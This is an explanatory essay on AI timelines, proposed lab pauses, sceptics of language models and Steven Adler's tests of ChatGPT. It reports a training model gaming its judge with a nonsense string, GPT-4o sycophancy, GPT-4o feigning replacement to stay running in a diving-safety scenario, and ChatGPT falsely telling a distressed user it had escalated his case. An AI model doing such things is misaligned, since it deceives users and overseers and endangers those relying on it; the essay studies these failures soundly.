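### Whether the labs would stop

Christiano thought a halt was reasonably likely if everyone at OpenAI and Anthropic agreed on it. That is a big condition, and he admitted that few people share his view. He didn't say where his colleagues on OpenAI's board stood.

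Anthropic's Amodei (2026) argued in September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, that companies must improve their models' capabilities more slowly so that safety work can keep up, though progress "will still seem fast". In November he called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". Christiano's halt is narrower than a pause on all development, but it would stop the work that most improves each new model.

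Still, companies can slow down when they are worried enough. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) notes that OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing their reinforcement learning to improve safety after AI agents from the labs broke into outside systems in the summer. These slowdowns responded to problems with the companies' own models. A halt to prevent theft would be harder for companies to accept, because better algorithms remain profitable even if a foreign government also has them.

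*Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) describes a lab that stops its capability research before its rivals do, moves the staff to alignment and products, and resumes if the others don't follow. The lab could define the pause to suit its own teams, which is much easier than negotiating a definition with rivals. Irving prefers this to a promise to pause once others do, because keeping that promise requires acting on ambiguous evidence about competitors, which companies rarely do. But the lab would face the same problem later, when it had to judge whether the others had followed before deciding to resume.

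Timing is another difficulty. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate between Daniel Kokotajlo and the researcher Ege Erdil hosted by Patel (2026), one objection to the labs pausing now was that "people still won't understand what's at stake". A halt that the public doesn't understand would have little political support once it became expensive. The reply in Christiano's case is that weak security is already visible, and fixing it doesn't require the public to believe in superintelligence.

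### Whether anyone could check

A halt on algorithmic work would be hard to verify. A large training run ties up many thousands of chips for weeks, which leaves records and uses a lot of power, but an algorithmic idea can start as a conversation and be tested first on a small fraction of a company's hardware. Product teams would also keep changing models, and an engineer who makes a chatbot cheaper to run may find a way to train the next one more efficiently. Any agreement would need a list of forbidden work, and people would argue about what the list covers. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose an agreement led by the United States and China to limit both large training runs and dangerous research. They make verification a key part of it because the two sides don't trust each other.

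Amodei calls his plan for embedded outside evaluators the key step in making any commitment to slow down verifiable. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, replies that METR, Amodei's example of an evaluator, has too few staff and close social ties to Anthropic, and that Anthropic could take away any authority it has. Cotra thinks the discussion of verification is premature because companies don't yet make standardised safety claims that anyone could prove false.

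Cotra's objection is weaker against a halt than against a claim that a model is safe. Evaluators don't need a theory of alignment to see which experiments a company runs and what its researchers are working on. With good access to computing records and staff, they would probably find a large secret programme. They probably wouldn't catch a few people working on ideas for after the halt, and a company that defines its own pause, as Irving suggests, can leave much of its research out of the definition.

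### Whether rivals would catch up

A halt can protect a lab's lead from theft, but the lab loses some of that lead while it waits. Suppose the lab is L months ahead of its nearest rival, and there is a probability q that the rival will steal its work and close the gap. If the lab carries on, its expected lead is (1 − q)L. If it halts for P months while the rival keeps going, and its new security prevents any theft, its lead is L − P. The halt leaves it further ahead only if P is less than qL. With a 12-month lead and a 50% chance of theft, the lab gains only if it halts for less than six months, the bottom of Christiano's range.

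This calculation understates the case for the proposal because it assumes that the rival advances just as fast when it has nothing new to copy. It also treats every theft as equally bad, while Christiano is most worried about a theft during an intelligence explosion, when a few months of automated research might produce more than years of human work. On that view, a lab should give up several months of ordinary progress to avoid a theft during that period. Someone who thinks an intelligence explosion is unlikely has much less reason to accept the trade.

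Christiano's 2023 warning about a pause in the West alone also applies here. The labs could buy more chips during the pause, so progress might be unusually fast when they resumed, and developers outside the agreement could keep improving their methods. In his September statement, Christiano wrote that companies can do a lot by themselves, including slowing down, but that reducing the risk to an acceptable level would take domestic and international coordination. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed because China was determined to race, he would resume as slowly as possible without losing the lead.

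## Researchers who left the labs and doubt that language models lead to AGI

Christiano's proposal assumes that today's methods might produce superintelligence within a year. Several of the field's best-known researchers have doubted that those methods could produce it that soon, or at all. They include Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who later ran Tesla's AI work; Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist until 2024; Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning who used to work at DeepMind; and Yann LeCun, who did early work on neural networks that recognise images and spent about 12 years at Meta.

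### How far off, and by what route

Thinking that AGI is far off is different from thinking that language models are the wrong way to build it, though people often group these sceptics together. In 2025 Karpathy expected AGI to take about a decade, mostly through improvements to today's technology. Sutton thinks language models cover only a fraction of intelligence, but considers his own alternative "within reach".

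| Researcher | Forecast | Are language models the wrong route? | Works at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karpathy | About a decade (October 2025) | No, but they need several more advances | Anthropic |
| Sutskever | 5 to 20 years to a system that learns as well as a person (November 2025) | Current methods will improve, then "peter out" | Safe Superintelligence |
| Sutton | No date, but "within reach" (2026) | Yes, as long as they stop learning after training | Oak Lab |
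| LeCun | Three to five years until something replaces them (January 2025) | Yes | Advanced Machine Intelligence |

Sutskever, Sutton and LeCun now lead companies that are developing other methods, so they gain if investors and recruits lose faith in language models. Sutskever's Safe Superintelligence (SSI) had raised $3 billion by November 2025. Sutton explained his views in 2026 on a podcast run by Sequoia Capital, a venture capital firm, and mentioned that he had talked to his hosts that day about investing. But the companies that sell language models have a much larger stake in the opposite view, and Sutton formed his opinions decades before his company was founded.

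### Karpathy on learning from rewards

In *Andrej Karpathy*, a podcast episode from October 2025, Karpathy told Patel he thought it would take about a decade before anyone could employ an agent like an intern, though companies were calling 2025 the year of agents. He said the agents of the time "just don't work" because they weren't intelligent enough, used computers badly and couldn't remember what people had told them. He said the ten-year figure came from intuition, after about 15 years of watching other people's predictions turn out right or wrong.

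He was also using a demanding definition of AGI that he remembers from OpenAI's early days, a system that can do any economically valuable task at least as well as a person. Most people now leave out physical work, which he called a major concession. He guessed that only 10% to 20% of the economy is work people can do from home.

Karpathy's main technical complaint was about reinforcement learning. If a model makes 100 attempts at a maths problem and three reach the right answer, training makes every step in those three attempts more likely in future, including wrong turns that the model later corrected. He called this "sucking supervision through a straw". When 3% of attempts succeed, a pass-or-fail grade carries about 0.19 bits of information on average (−0.03 log₂ 0.03 − 0.97 log₂ 0.97), where one fair coin toss carries one bit. All 100 attempts together yield about 19 bits, spread over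 what may be hundreds of thousands of words of reasoning. In pre-training, by contrast, the model gets a correction at every word.

The obvious remedy is to grade each step, but nobody can do that reliably and automatically for most problems. Labs use a second language model as the judge, and the model in training learns to exploit the judge's mistakes. Karpathy described a case in which the model's scores suddenly became perfect. Its solutions began sensibly and then turned into "dhdhdhdh", a string that wasn't in the judge's training data and happened to get full marks. Engineers can train the judge to reject that string, but endless other strings could also fool it.

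Researchers could test how much this matters by training two copies of a model on the same problems with the same computing power, grading one copy only at the end and the other reliably at every step. If Karpathy is right, the copy graded at every step should need far fewer attempts, and its advantage should grow as the problems get longer.

Karpathy had another reason for doubting that AI would soon speed up AI research. He had just written nanochat, about 8,000 lines of code for building a small chatbot from scratch, and coding agents had been little help. For example, he had written his own routine for synchronizing eight chips, and the models kept trying to replace it with the standard one. He concluded that they were "not very good at code that has never been written before", which is what AI researchers mostly need. He agreed with Patel that this was why he had longer timelines than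 people who expect an intelligence explosion.

Even so, he expected the AI of 2035 to be "probably still a giant neural network trained with gradient descent", the usual method of adjusting a network's numbers in small steps to reduce its errors. He thought it would take perhaps three to five more advances on the scale of reinforcement learning, along with better data, chips and software. He also expected AI to keep annual economic growth at about 2%, as earlier waves of automation had.

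### Sutskever on generalisation

A month later Sutskever told Patel, in *Ilya Sutskever*, that a system able to learn as well as a human, and to become superhuman as a result, was "5 to 20" years away. Karpathy was forecasting a slightly different event. Sutskever pointed out that a person wouldn't count as an AGI under the usual definitions, because nobody starts out knowing how to do every job. He imagined something like a brilliant 15-year-old who knows little but could learn to be a doctor or a programmer.

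He thinks current methods can't produce this because the models "generalize dramatically worse than people". He compares two students. One practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique, while the other practises for 100 hours and also does very well. Most people would expect the second to have the better career. Today's models, he says, resemble the first student but with even more practice. Companies make this worse when they choose training exercises that resemble the public tests they want to score well on. That could explain why a model does very well on a hard test but, when asked to fix a bug, introduces a new one and then brings back the original.

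Sutskever accepts that evolution explains why people seem to learn to see and move so quickly, since our ancestors needed these skills for hundreds of millions of years. But people also learn to write software from far fewer examples than a model needs, and none of their ancestors evolved to do that. He takes this as a sign that the brain has a better way of learning. He admits that neurons may do more computation than researchers think, which would make the brain harder to match.

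Sutskever expects labs to address the weak learning signal, Karpathy's main complaint, by making more use of a value function, which estimates partway through a task how well it is going. A chess player who loses a piece for nothing, for example, can tell the move was bad without finishing the game. But Sutskever thinks anything a value function makes possible can also be done without one, just more slowly. So he regards poor generalisation as a deeper fault than the weak signal, which only slows learning.

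Researchers could test Sutskever's claim by giving people and a model a video game released after the model's training ended, then measuring how many hours each needs to reach the same score. If he is right, the model should need far more hours, even if it has practised thousands of other games. To test transfer, they could train a model heavily on programming contests and measure how much better it gets at maintaining a large, unfamiliar program.

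Nobody outside SSI can judge his solution, because he says he can't discuss it freely. His forecast is also hard to test. He expects the existing companies to earn "stupendous revenue" even if their methods stall, so their commercial success wouldn't be evidence against it, and the range he gives doesn't begin until late 2030. SSI planned to build superintelligence without releasing weaker products along the way, but he now thinks it matters more for people to see powerful AI in advance, because hardly anyone can imagine it from a description.

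### Sutton on learning on the job

Patel's *Richard Sutton*, from September 2025, used the headline "Father of RL thinks LLMs are a dead end". Sutton is milder than that in Sequoia Capital's 2026 interview, *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*. He calls language models "an amazing scientific breakthrough" and estimates that fluent language makes up 20% to 25% of intelligence, but he objects when people treat language as the whole of it.

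His main objection is that a language model stops learning when its developers release it. An assistant can keep notes about a user and reread them, but its weights don't change. Sutton and Javed, his former student and the co-founder of Oak Lab, think this can't be enough. They argue that the world is far more complicated than any mind in it, if only because it contains so many other minds, so every agent has to rely on rough approximations and keep adjusting them to the part of the world it is in.

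For the same reason, Sutton considers it "a big mistake" to rely on synthetic data, which programs generate when human writing runs short. A simulated world is always much smaller than the real one. Javed adds that engineers have to decide which synthetic data is worth having. For example, an expert would have to work out what to simulate for a drone that navigates by echo like a bat, unless the drone learned from its own flights.

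Catastrophic forgetting prevents labs from simply leaving training on. When a model learns from a single new example, it changes weights that also store older knowledge, and damages that knowledge. Javed says the coding tool Cursor avoids this by collecting data from many users and updating its model in large batches. That works for habits that users share, but poorly for teaching a model something that only one person cares about.

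Sutton says the problem is "totally curable". Each weight would get its own learning speed, set so low for most weights that a new example would barely change them. Oak Lab also builds on continual backprop, a method Sutton and colleagues published in *Nature*. Ordinary training starts from a network of random numbers and gradually loses that initial variety. Continual backprop keeps adding a few new random units, and training develops the useful ones. Javed doesn't think anyone could add these methods to an existing model, but he says someone could use them to train a new foundation model from scratch. If he is right, the problem comes from how labs train language models today, and a future language model might not have it.

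A fair trial would put two versions of an assistant in the same office for six months, one with fixed weights and an excellent system of notes, and the other updating its weights as it worked. Researchers would then give both new tasks from that office and retest their old skills for forgetting. If the version with notes did just as well, the gap that worries Sutton would matter little in practice.

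Patel replied to Sutton on the Dwarkesh Podcast that imitation and learning from experience are much more alike than Sutton allows, because predicting the next word is like reinforcement learning in which each episode lasts one word. He also compares human text to fossil fuel, which will run out but has carried civilisation a long way. He expects language models to reach AGI first and then build successors along the lines Sutton wants. If Patel is right, Sutton could be right about the best design for a mind but wrong to suggest that language models won't lead to AGI.

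### LeCun on the physical world

In LeCun's best-known example, a teenager can learn to drive with about ten hours of practice, while self-driving systems have needed enormous amounts of data. He attributes this to the teenager's world model, an internal sense of what will happen when things move, fall or collide. Text leaves most of this out, so a system that learns mainly from text is unlikely to acquire it.

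In his 2022 paper *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, LeCun proposed training AI, for instance on video, to predict what happens next in the world. The system would ignore unpredictable details, such as the exact movement of every leaf, and predict only the important features of a scene. It could then plan by imagining the results of different actions. At Davos in January 2025, he predicted that the language-model approach would last another three to five years. That November he announced that he was leaving Meta to found Advanced Machine Intelligence, which is developing world models.

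Sutskever brought up the learner driver example in his interview with Patel but wasn't fully persuaded by it. He remembers being excited about cars at five and is fairly sure he could already recognise them well enough to drive, although a child that age has seen little of the world. If evolution supplies most of that ability, the ten hours of practice reveal little about how people learn.

A cleaner test would use objects that behave in unfamiliar ways. Researchers could show a system a few videos of a new material or mechanism, then stop another video just before something happens and ask what comes next. People do this easily with a new toy, and a system with a good world model should too. A system that relies on written descriptions should struggle, because none would exist for the new object.

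### Karpathy's change of mind

Karpathy's view of agents changed after about two months. In November 2025 he still wrote about 80% of his code by hand, according to The Decoder's *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes "mostly in English"*. By December agents were writing 80% of it. He thought they had crossed "some kind of threshold of coherence" that month, and called the switch the biggest change to how he worked in about two decades of programming. The agents still made unchecked assumptions and sometimes wrote 1,000 lines where 100 would do. In March 2026 he said on a podcast that he had hardly typed a line of code since December, according to Fortune (2026).

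In May he joined Anthropic. According to Axios' *OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy joins Anthropic* (2026), he would help launch a team that uses the company's model, Claude, to speed up pre-training research. In October 2025 he had said he expected slow progress, partly because the models were weak at this sort of work. He said the next few years of language models would be "especially formative" but didn't give a new date for AGI.

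The idea that useful agents were a decade away has proved wrong for programming, and some of the evidence comes from Karpathy himself. His AGI forecast is still open because his definition of AGI also covers every other job and physical work.

His doubt about original research code has also weakened. In November 2026, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's work. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's contribution to research probably accounted for most of the increase. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the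 reasoning. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, thinks that extra computing power for experiments probably explains part of the increase.

### Longer and longer tasks

METR also publishes the best-known measure of how quickly agents are improving. It gives AI models tasks, mostly in software, that skilled people have also done, and measures each task's length by how long those people took. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time, so a model with a five-hour horizon has a 50% chance of completing a task that would take a person five hours. The model itself may finish in minutes.

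In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, writes that it was about five hours by the start of 2026 and that a model released soon afterwards reached about 12. The 12-hour estimate had a wide 95% confidence interval, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks long enough to challenge the model. METR has since added harder ones. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, estimate that the best public models had horizons of up to 27 hours in November, and that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. In January Cotra had guessed 24 hours for the end of the year, but by March she thought that was much too low. The November figure is close to her original guess, although METR measured it on a different set of tasks.

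Sutskever expects current methods to peter out eventually, and these measurements give no sign that this has begun. He didn't say when it would happen, so they weaken his claim without refuting it. They are stronger evidence against the idea that sparse rewards would soon hold models back. A longer task still produces only one grade per attempt, so progress should have become harder as tasks grew from one hour to 27, but it didn't slow down. The labs may have compensated by using far more computing power or by finding better ways to grade partial work, which Karpathy had expected them to look for. He may well be right about the problem, but it hasn't held models back much so far.

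The results look less impressive where no program can check the answer. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays an MIT Technology Review story, describes two such tasks. In one, METR asked models to design new tests of AI ability, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. This roughly fits Sutskever's comparison of the two students, which would predict excellent results in subjects the models have practised extensively and weaker judgement elsewhere. However, Kinniment and colleagues find that models are improving on tasks that are hard to score, so the weakness may be temporary.

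Time horizons barely test Sutton's objection, because the model starts each task afresh and never has to learn a workplace over several months. That could change if the trend continues. New employees often take about six months, or roughly 1,000 working hours, to become fully useful. Getting from 27 hours to 1,000 would take 5.2 doublings, or about 19 months at the current rate, which would be mid-2028. If models with fixed weights can do jobs of that length, the gap Sutton describes can't matter very much. He will have much better evidence than he has today if progress stalls at the point where people start to rely on what they have learned during the task.

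### The Riemann hypothesis

In November 2026 Claude and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. They wrote the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Anthropic then used Claude to cut the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000 (Mowshowitz 2026, *AI #196*). The proof followed the hundreds of smaller results that Christiano had pointed to, and Google has since added proofs of its own.

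These results refute the crudest form of scepticism, that a language model can only rearrange what people have already written. They also count against Karpathy's remark about code that nobody has written before, since nobody had written the proof before. Javed told Sequoia Capital that the ability to discover new abstractions and plan with them was "totally missing" from current systems. That claim is now hard to defend for mathematics, although some of the credit belongs to Alpöge, who guided the approach at first.

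But the sceptics' objections have the least force in mathematics. Lean rejects faulty steps and strings of nonsense at once, which gives a model the detailed, reliable feedback that Karpathy said reinforcement learning lacks. Sutton similarly says that in mathematics and games like Go, the rules are known, so a program can plan by working out exactly where each move leads. In most of life an agent has to discover the rules for itself, and he sees almost no examples of AI learning a model of the world and then planning with it.

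Sutskever's claim about generalisation also still holds. His first student, who practised for 10,000 hours, might also prove a famous theorem. The proof shows how far a model can get with an immense amount of training, but his complaint was that it needs so much. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel observes that GPT-6 "can solve Millennium Prize problems, but it can't be my video editor". The Millennium Prize problems are seven famous mathematics problems, including the Riemann hypothesis, each with a $1 million prize. Most people would find editing a podcast much easier, but the editor has to learn one person's taste from a few corrections and remember it the next week.

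### Robots

LeCun claims that text teaches a model too little about the physical world. METR's time horizons and the Riemann proof don't test this claim, because software and mathematics don't require a sense of how objects move. A language model that could control a robot well would weaken his claim, but it wouldn't show that the model had learned about the world as efficiently as a child does.

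Success with a simulated robot would count for less because, as Sutton points out, no simulator fully captures things like the friction and wear in a real robot's motors. Ege Erdil, a Google DeepMind researcher, told Patel he expects that by next year AI will control real robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed. He also expects AI to beat any video game on Steam, the largest online games shop, but that would impress Sutskever only if the AI learned each game about as quickly as a person.

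### Whether the gaps would slow anything down

Most of the limitations the sceptics described remain in some form, especially the lack of learning on the job. In the podcast episode *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026* (2026), recorded in July, Rob Wiblin calls the gap between AI's performance on clean and messy work one of the four biggest unresolved questions in forecasting AGI. Researchers have tried to measure this gap by putting AI in charge of simulated vending machines and of a real café and shop, where it must deal with staff, suppliers and government paperwork.

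How long a weakness in AI models lasts depends largely on whether humans or AIs are doing the research to fix it. Kokotajlo, who led *AI 2027*, told Patel that AI research would more likely than not be fully automated in 2027, and that weaknesses such as the need for so much data would then "melt away relatively quickly". Someone who believes this can accept nearly everything Sutskever and Sutton say about today's models and still expect superintelligence soon. Erdil gives such a rapid feedback loop only a 10% to 20% chance over the next three years. His median date for full automation is 2040, later than Karpathy's ten-year estimate would suggest, but he doesn't base this on language models being the wrong route.

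Patel has moved towards Kokotajlo's side. For a year and a half he argued that the models' inability to learn on the job made them much less useful, and he still thinks so. But he now expects superintelligence by 2030, because he thinks AI research is a field where progress is easy to check. A researcher can measure how well a model predicts text it has never seen, or how fast it masters a new game, and an AI could work on improving those scores without being good at anything else. Tadepalli replies that the METR report on Anthropic concerns only the automation of AI research. The report gives no reason to change their mind to someone who thought progress would stall between an excellent AI researcher and an AI that is excellent at everything, perhaps for lack of data from other fields.

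Patel and Jerry Han, a Princeton student, compared training datasets and model designs from 2019 to 2026 and found that better data explained more of the progress in pre-training than better designs did. The data improved mainly because researchers got better at filtering it and at generating synthetic examples, which takes skill in machine learning but no expertise in other subjects. This counts against Sutton's view that synthetic data is a mistake, and it suggests that AI could automate much of the work. But it supports Javed on one point, since people were still deciding which data was good.

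Cindy Wu, one of Patel's critics, thinks he skips the hardest part of building AGI, which is turning a vague idea such as good judgement into a measurement that an AI can't cheat. Someone has to do this before an AI can improve a score, and she considers it most of the work. METR's exercise in designing new tests comes close to measuring this skill, and its staff found nothing they could use.

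## Steven Adler's independent tests of ChatGPT

Much of Steven Adler's job at OpenAI was finding ways to measure vague qualities. He led the company's tests for dangerous capabilities, which checked, for example, whether ChatGPT could trick users into accepting insecure code or persuade them to vote a certain way. After leaving, he published three investigations of ChatGPT in his newsletter, *Clear-Eyed AI*, between May and October 2025. He no longer had access to OpenAI's data or unreleased models, so he relied mainly on public models, tests that others had released and a transcript that a user gave him.

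### The update that flattered users

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and made it noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company began withdrawing the update three days later.

One likely cause was that OpenAI had started using users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers as a reward in training. People tend to like answers that agree with them. The company thought the new reward had weakened the main one, which had kept flattery in check. It also found that ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations sometimes made the problem worse.

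Before the release, some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that something was slightly off. But the automated tests and trials with a small share of users looked good, so the company went ahead. Willison, a software developer who follows these models closely, considered that decision the biggest mistake.

None of OpenAI's pre-release tests measured sycophancy. In *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?*, Adler wanted to find out what such tests would have shown and whether the repaired model was still sycophantic. He took sycophancy tests that Anthropic had already published and adapted them to OpenAI's evaluation software in just under an hour. Each run covered 200 questions and cost about 25 cents. The basic measure was how often the model agreed with a user without good reason. In one test, users reveal their politics and then ask the model to choose between two political views.

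Adler called the results "extremely weird". He concluded that the sycophancy was far from fixed and that OpenAI might have over-corrected, because in some versions of the test the model consistently disagreed with the user.

A model that ignores the user's opinion when choosing between two equally good options should agree with the user about half the time. Over 200 questions, chance would usually keep the rate of agreement between 43% and 57%. A model that never agrees with the user is therefore still basing its answers on the user's opinion, by choosing the opposite. A company that checked only for a low sycophancy score would give such a model the best possible rating.

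Adler's questions were short and artificial, and he didn't test the ChatGPT app, where OpenAI adds its own instructions and the user's stored memories. Sycophancy also takes several forms. *syco-bench*, a public set of tests, separately measures how much a model sides with the user in an argument, copies the user's opinions, favours the user's ideas over other people's and plays along with delusions. Results on the four tests are only weakly related, so a model could do well on political questions and still encourage someone who believes he can't die.

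Adler's results therefore don't reliably estimate how sycophantic ChatGPT was that May, but they show that OpenAI could have tested for sycophancy with little effort. One former employee could set up this kind of test in an hour, and OpenAI had released the model to hundreds of millions of people without running one.

### Whether ChatGPT would risk a user's life to stay online

In June 2025 Adler tested whether GPT-4o would put its own survival before a user's safety. He asked it to play the part of software that people's lives depend on, such as a diving safety program called ScubaGPT. Safer software was available, and the model could either let that software replace it or keep running and only make the user think it had been replaced.

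TechCrunch's *ChatGPT will avoid being shut down in some life-threatening scenarios* (2025) reports that GPT-4o kept itself running up to 72% of the time in some test scenarios and as little as 18% in others. Adler didn't find the same behaviour in o3, a more advanced OpenAI model. Eastgate Software says this may be because OpenAI trained o3 to reason about its safety rules before answering. OpenAI declined to comment on the results.

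This wide range makes it hard to say that GPT-4o has a survival instinct, since a strong and stable drive should appear however the scenario is worded. GPT-4o was also playing a character. It had learned from a lot of fiction in which computers resist being switched off, so it may have continued the story in a familiar way. *AI self preservation is probably due to instruction* makes a related objection to similar experiments, citing tests in which models always complied with a shutdown when their instructions contained no conflicting goals.

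According to Audacy's *ChatGPT could self preserve even at the risk of it's user*, Adler also showed ChatGPT the ScubaGPT scenario and asked whether it was a test, and the model said yes roughly 100% of the time. He thought this could make the results less worrying, because the model might behave better when lives were really at stake. But it also makes good test results harder to trust, which is a problem for auditors too. The question itself may suggest the answer, so it would help to know how often ChatGPT says the same about ordinary conversations.

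To separate self-preservation from a general reluctance to replace things, researchers could repeat each scenario with someone else's program as the old software. If GPT-4o protected that program just as often, its answers would have little to do with its own survival. The practical danger would remain either way, because faulty software endangers a diver even if the model was only acting out a story. The 18% result matters for the same reason, since safety software that deceives its users that often would be unacceptable.

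### A million words with Allan Brooks

In May 2025 Allan Brooks, a Canadian small-business owner with no history of mental illness, asked ChatGPT an innocuous question about mathematics. Over three weeks and about 300 hours, the chatbot convinced him that he had discovered a formula with limitless potential and that the fate of the world depended on him. Brooks wrote about 90,000 words, and ChatGPT wrote more than a million. Google's chatbot, Gemini, helped him break free of these beliefs, according to *An ex-OpenAI researcher’s study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation* (Nolan, 2025).

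The New York Times told Brooks's story that August. Adler then contacted Brooks and obtained the full transcript, which is longer than all seven Harry Potter books combined, according to *Ex-OpenAI researcher dissects one of ChatGPT’s delusional spirals*. Adler published his analysis in early October.

The sycophantic April update can't have been the whole cause of the trouble, and withdrawing it didn't solve the problem. OpenAI had withdrawn it in late April, so Brooks was talking to a version that was supposed to be better. In March, before the update, Altman and other leaders had already received puzzling emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as nobody ever had, according to a New York Times article quoted in *Chatbot Psychosis* (2025).

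Adler tested ChatGPT's messages to Brooks with classifiers that OpenAI had developed with the MIT Media Lab and released publicly that March. These classifiers use a language model to judge whether a chatbot's message has a particular property, such as agreeing with everything the user says. Adler ran them on a sample of 200 messages. They labeled more than 85% of ChatGPT's messages as showing "unwavering agreement" with Brooks, a result that Futurism also reports, and more than 90% as affirming that he was unique.

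If the sample was random, the true share of agreeing messages in the transcript is probably within about five percentage points of Adler's figure. The figure is harder to interpret without the same measurement for ordinary conversations, since a chatbot that helps someone revise an essay may also agree with most of what they say. The classifiers also don't distinguish unwavering agreement with a true idea, which is harmless, from unwavering agreement with a false one like Brooks's.

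Adler told Nolan that OpenAI had the tools to detect this behaviour but that the signal was "disconnected from the rest of the safety loop". From outside, he couldn't tell whether the company was running the classifiers and ignoring the results or not running them. The New York Times reported that OpenAI's investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, and weren't yet searching conversations for signs of psychological distress, which makes the second explanation more likely.

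Detecting such cases among all of ChatGPT's users would be harder than finding them in one transcript. Raicu's *About Chatbot Psychosis* reports that in October OpenAI estimated that about 0.07% of its weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. With 800 million weekly users, that is about 560,000 people. A detector that caught 85% of them and wrongly flagged 1% of everyone else would flag 476,000 people correctly and about eight million by mistake, so about 17 of every 18 alerts would be false.

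No support team could review that many conversations. But OpenAI could require hundreds of warning signs in one conversation before alerting a human, and the Brooks transcript would still have easily qualified. It could also respond automatically in ways that do little harm when the alert is wrong. Adler suggested nudging people to end long sessions and start new ones, partly because OpenAI had acknowledged that its safeguards can degrade in long conversations.

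### The report that ChatGPT never sent

When Brooks realised what had happened, he told ChatGPT that OpenAI needed to know. ChatGPT replied that it was "going to escalate this conversation internally right now for review by OpenAI". Brooks asked whether this was true. ChatGPT insisted that it was, and a few hours later told him the conversation was "marked for human review as a high-severity incident".

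All of this was false. ChatGPT had no way to send a conversation to a human reviewer. The claims were so insistent that Adler, who had worked at OpenAI for four years, wondered whether the company had added the ability since he left. When he asked, OpenAI confirmed that it hadn't.

Brooks then wrote to OpenAI's support team and offered to send the transcripts. He described serious psychological harm and said that ChatGPT had urged him to contact the National Security Agency. After he exchanged messages with an automated screening system, the team told him how to change the name ChatGPT called him and the details it remembered about him. When he asked for his case to go to the safety or legal team, he got a generic message about chatbots making mistakes.

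Adler found this failure in documents that Brooks could show him, so the finding doesn't depend on a classifier or a statistical estimate. Brooks's case alone doesn't show that the failure was typical, but a later outside test suggests that he wasn't just unlucky. The Center for Countering Digital Hate's *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports* describes that test, in which the group sent the company 20 reports of harmful content.

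Adler recommended staffing support teams properly, making chatbots honest about what they can do, and using the safety tools that companies already have. Such honesty could prevent a particularly dangerous mistake, because someone who believes ChatGPT has already reported a problem may not look for help elsewhere. Adler described another distressed user who thought ChatGPT was passing his messages to OpenAI's executives. Police later shot the man dead after he charged at them with a knife.

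Brooks has since sued OpenAI. In his amended complaint, posted by the Tech Justice Law Project (2025), he alleges that GPT-4o is a defective product and that Altman knowingly rushed its release while bypassing safety procedures. Through the lawsuit, Brooks's lawyers could obtain internal records that Adler never had.

### The New York Times essay

In mid-October 2025 Altman said that OpenAI had mitigated the serious mental health problems linked to ChatGPT. He said the company would therefore relax its restrictions and, from December, allow erotica for verified adults. Adler responded two weeks later in an opinion essay for The New York Times.

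Adler had dealt with erotica at OpenAI in 2021, when he led product safety. One customer ran a text adventure game in which OpenAI's model wrote stories based on players' choices. Many of the stories became sexual, and some involved children or violence. Players often started this, but sometimes the model did. OpenAI eventually banned erotic uses. Adler wrote that he did not object in principle to adults using AI for erotica, but worried about people who were already struggling or had become intensely attached to a chatbot.

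Adler wanted OpenAI to prove that it had fixed the mental health problems and to publish figures on them regularly, perhaps every quarter. The company had released its estimate of 0.07% the day before the essay appeared. Adler welcomed this but noted that it lacked figures for earlier months, so nobody could tell whether the problems had eased.

OpenAI also reported a 65% to 80% reduction in responses that fell short of its standards. That figure means little without the original failure rate, since an 80% reduction could be a drop from 50% to 10% or from 1% to 0.2%. OpenAI also wrote the standards and judged the responses.

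A fixed schedule would stop OpenAI from publishing only when the news was good, a habit Adler had already warned about in his newsletter. But the company could still choose what to count. Checking its figures would require outsiders with access to its logs, such as the auditors Brundage proposes.

A reader could reasonably object to how the essay joined mental health and erotica. Brooks's delusions grew out of a conversation about mathematics, and evidence that ChatGPT can reinforce delusions isn't evidence that erotica harms adults. Adler's argument works better as a reply to Altman, who had given progress on mental health as the reason for allowing erotica, so it was fair to ask OpenAI for evidence of that progress.

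### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI accepted much of the early criticism. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. It later said that a model's behavioural problems could block its release even when other tests looked good, and that it would add tests for sycophancy. Those tests would have addressed the gap that Adler's 25-cent test exposed.

GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o as the default model in August 2025. Wizwand's *Sycophancy Evaluation on Early A/B tests Online prevalence* lists early comparisons among live users, in which sycophancy was 69% less common with GPT-5 among free users and 75% less common among paying users. These figures come from real conversations, which Adler's tests did not use, but OpenAI produced them itself.

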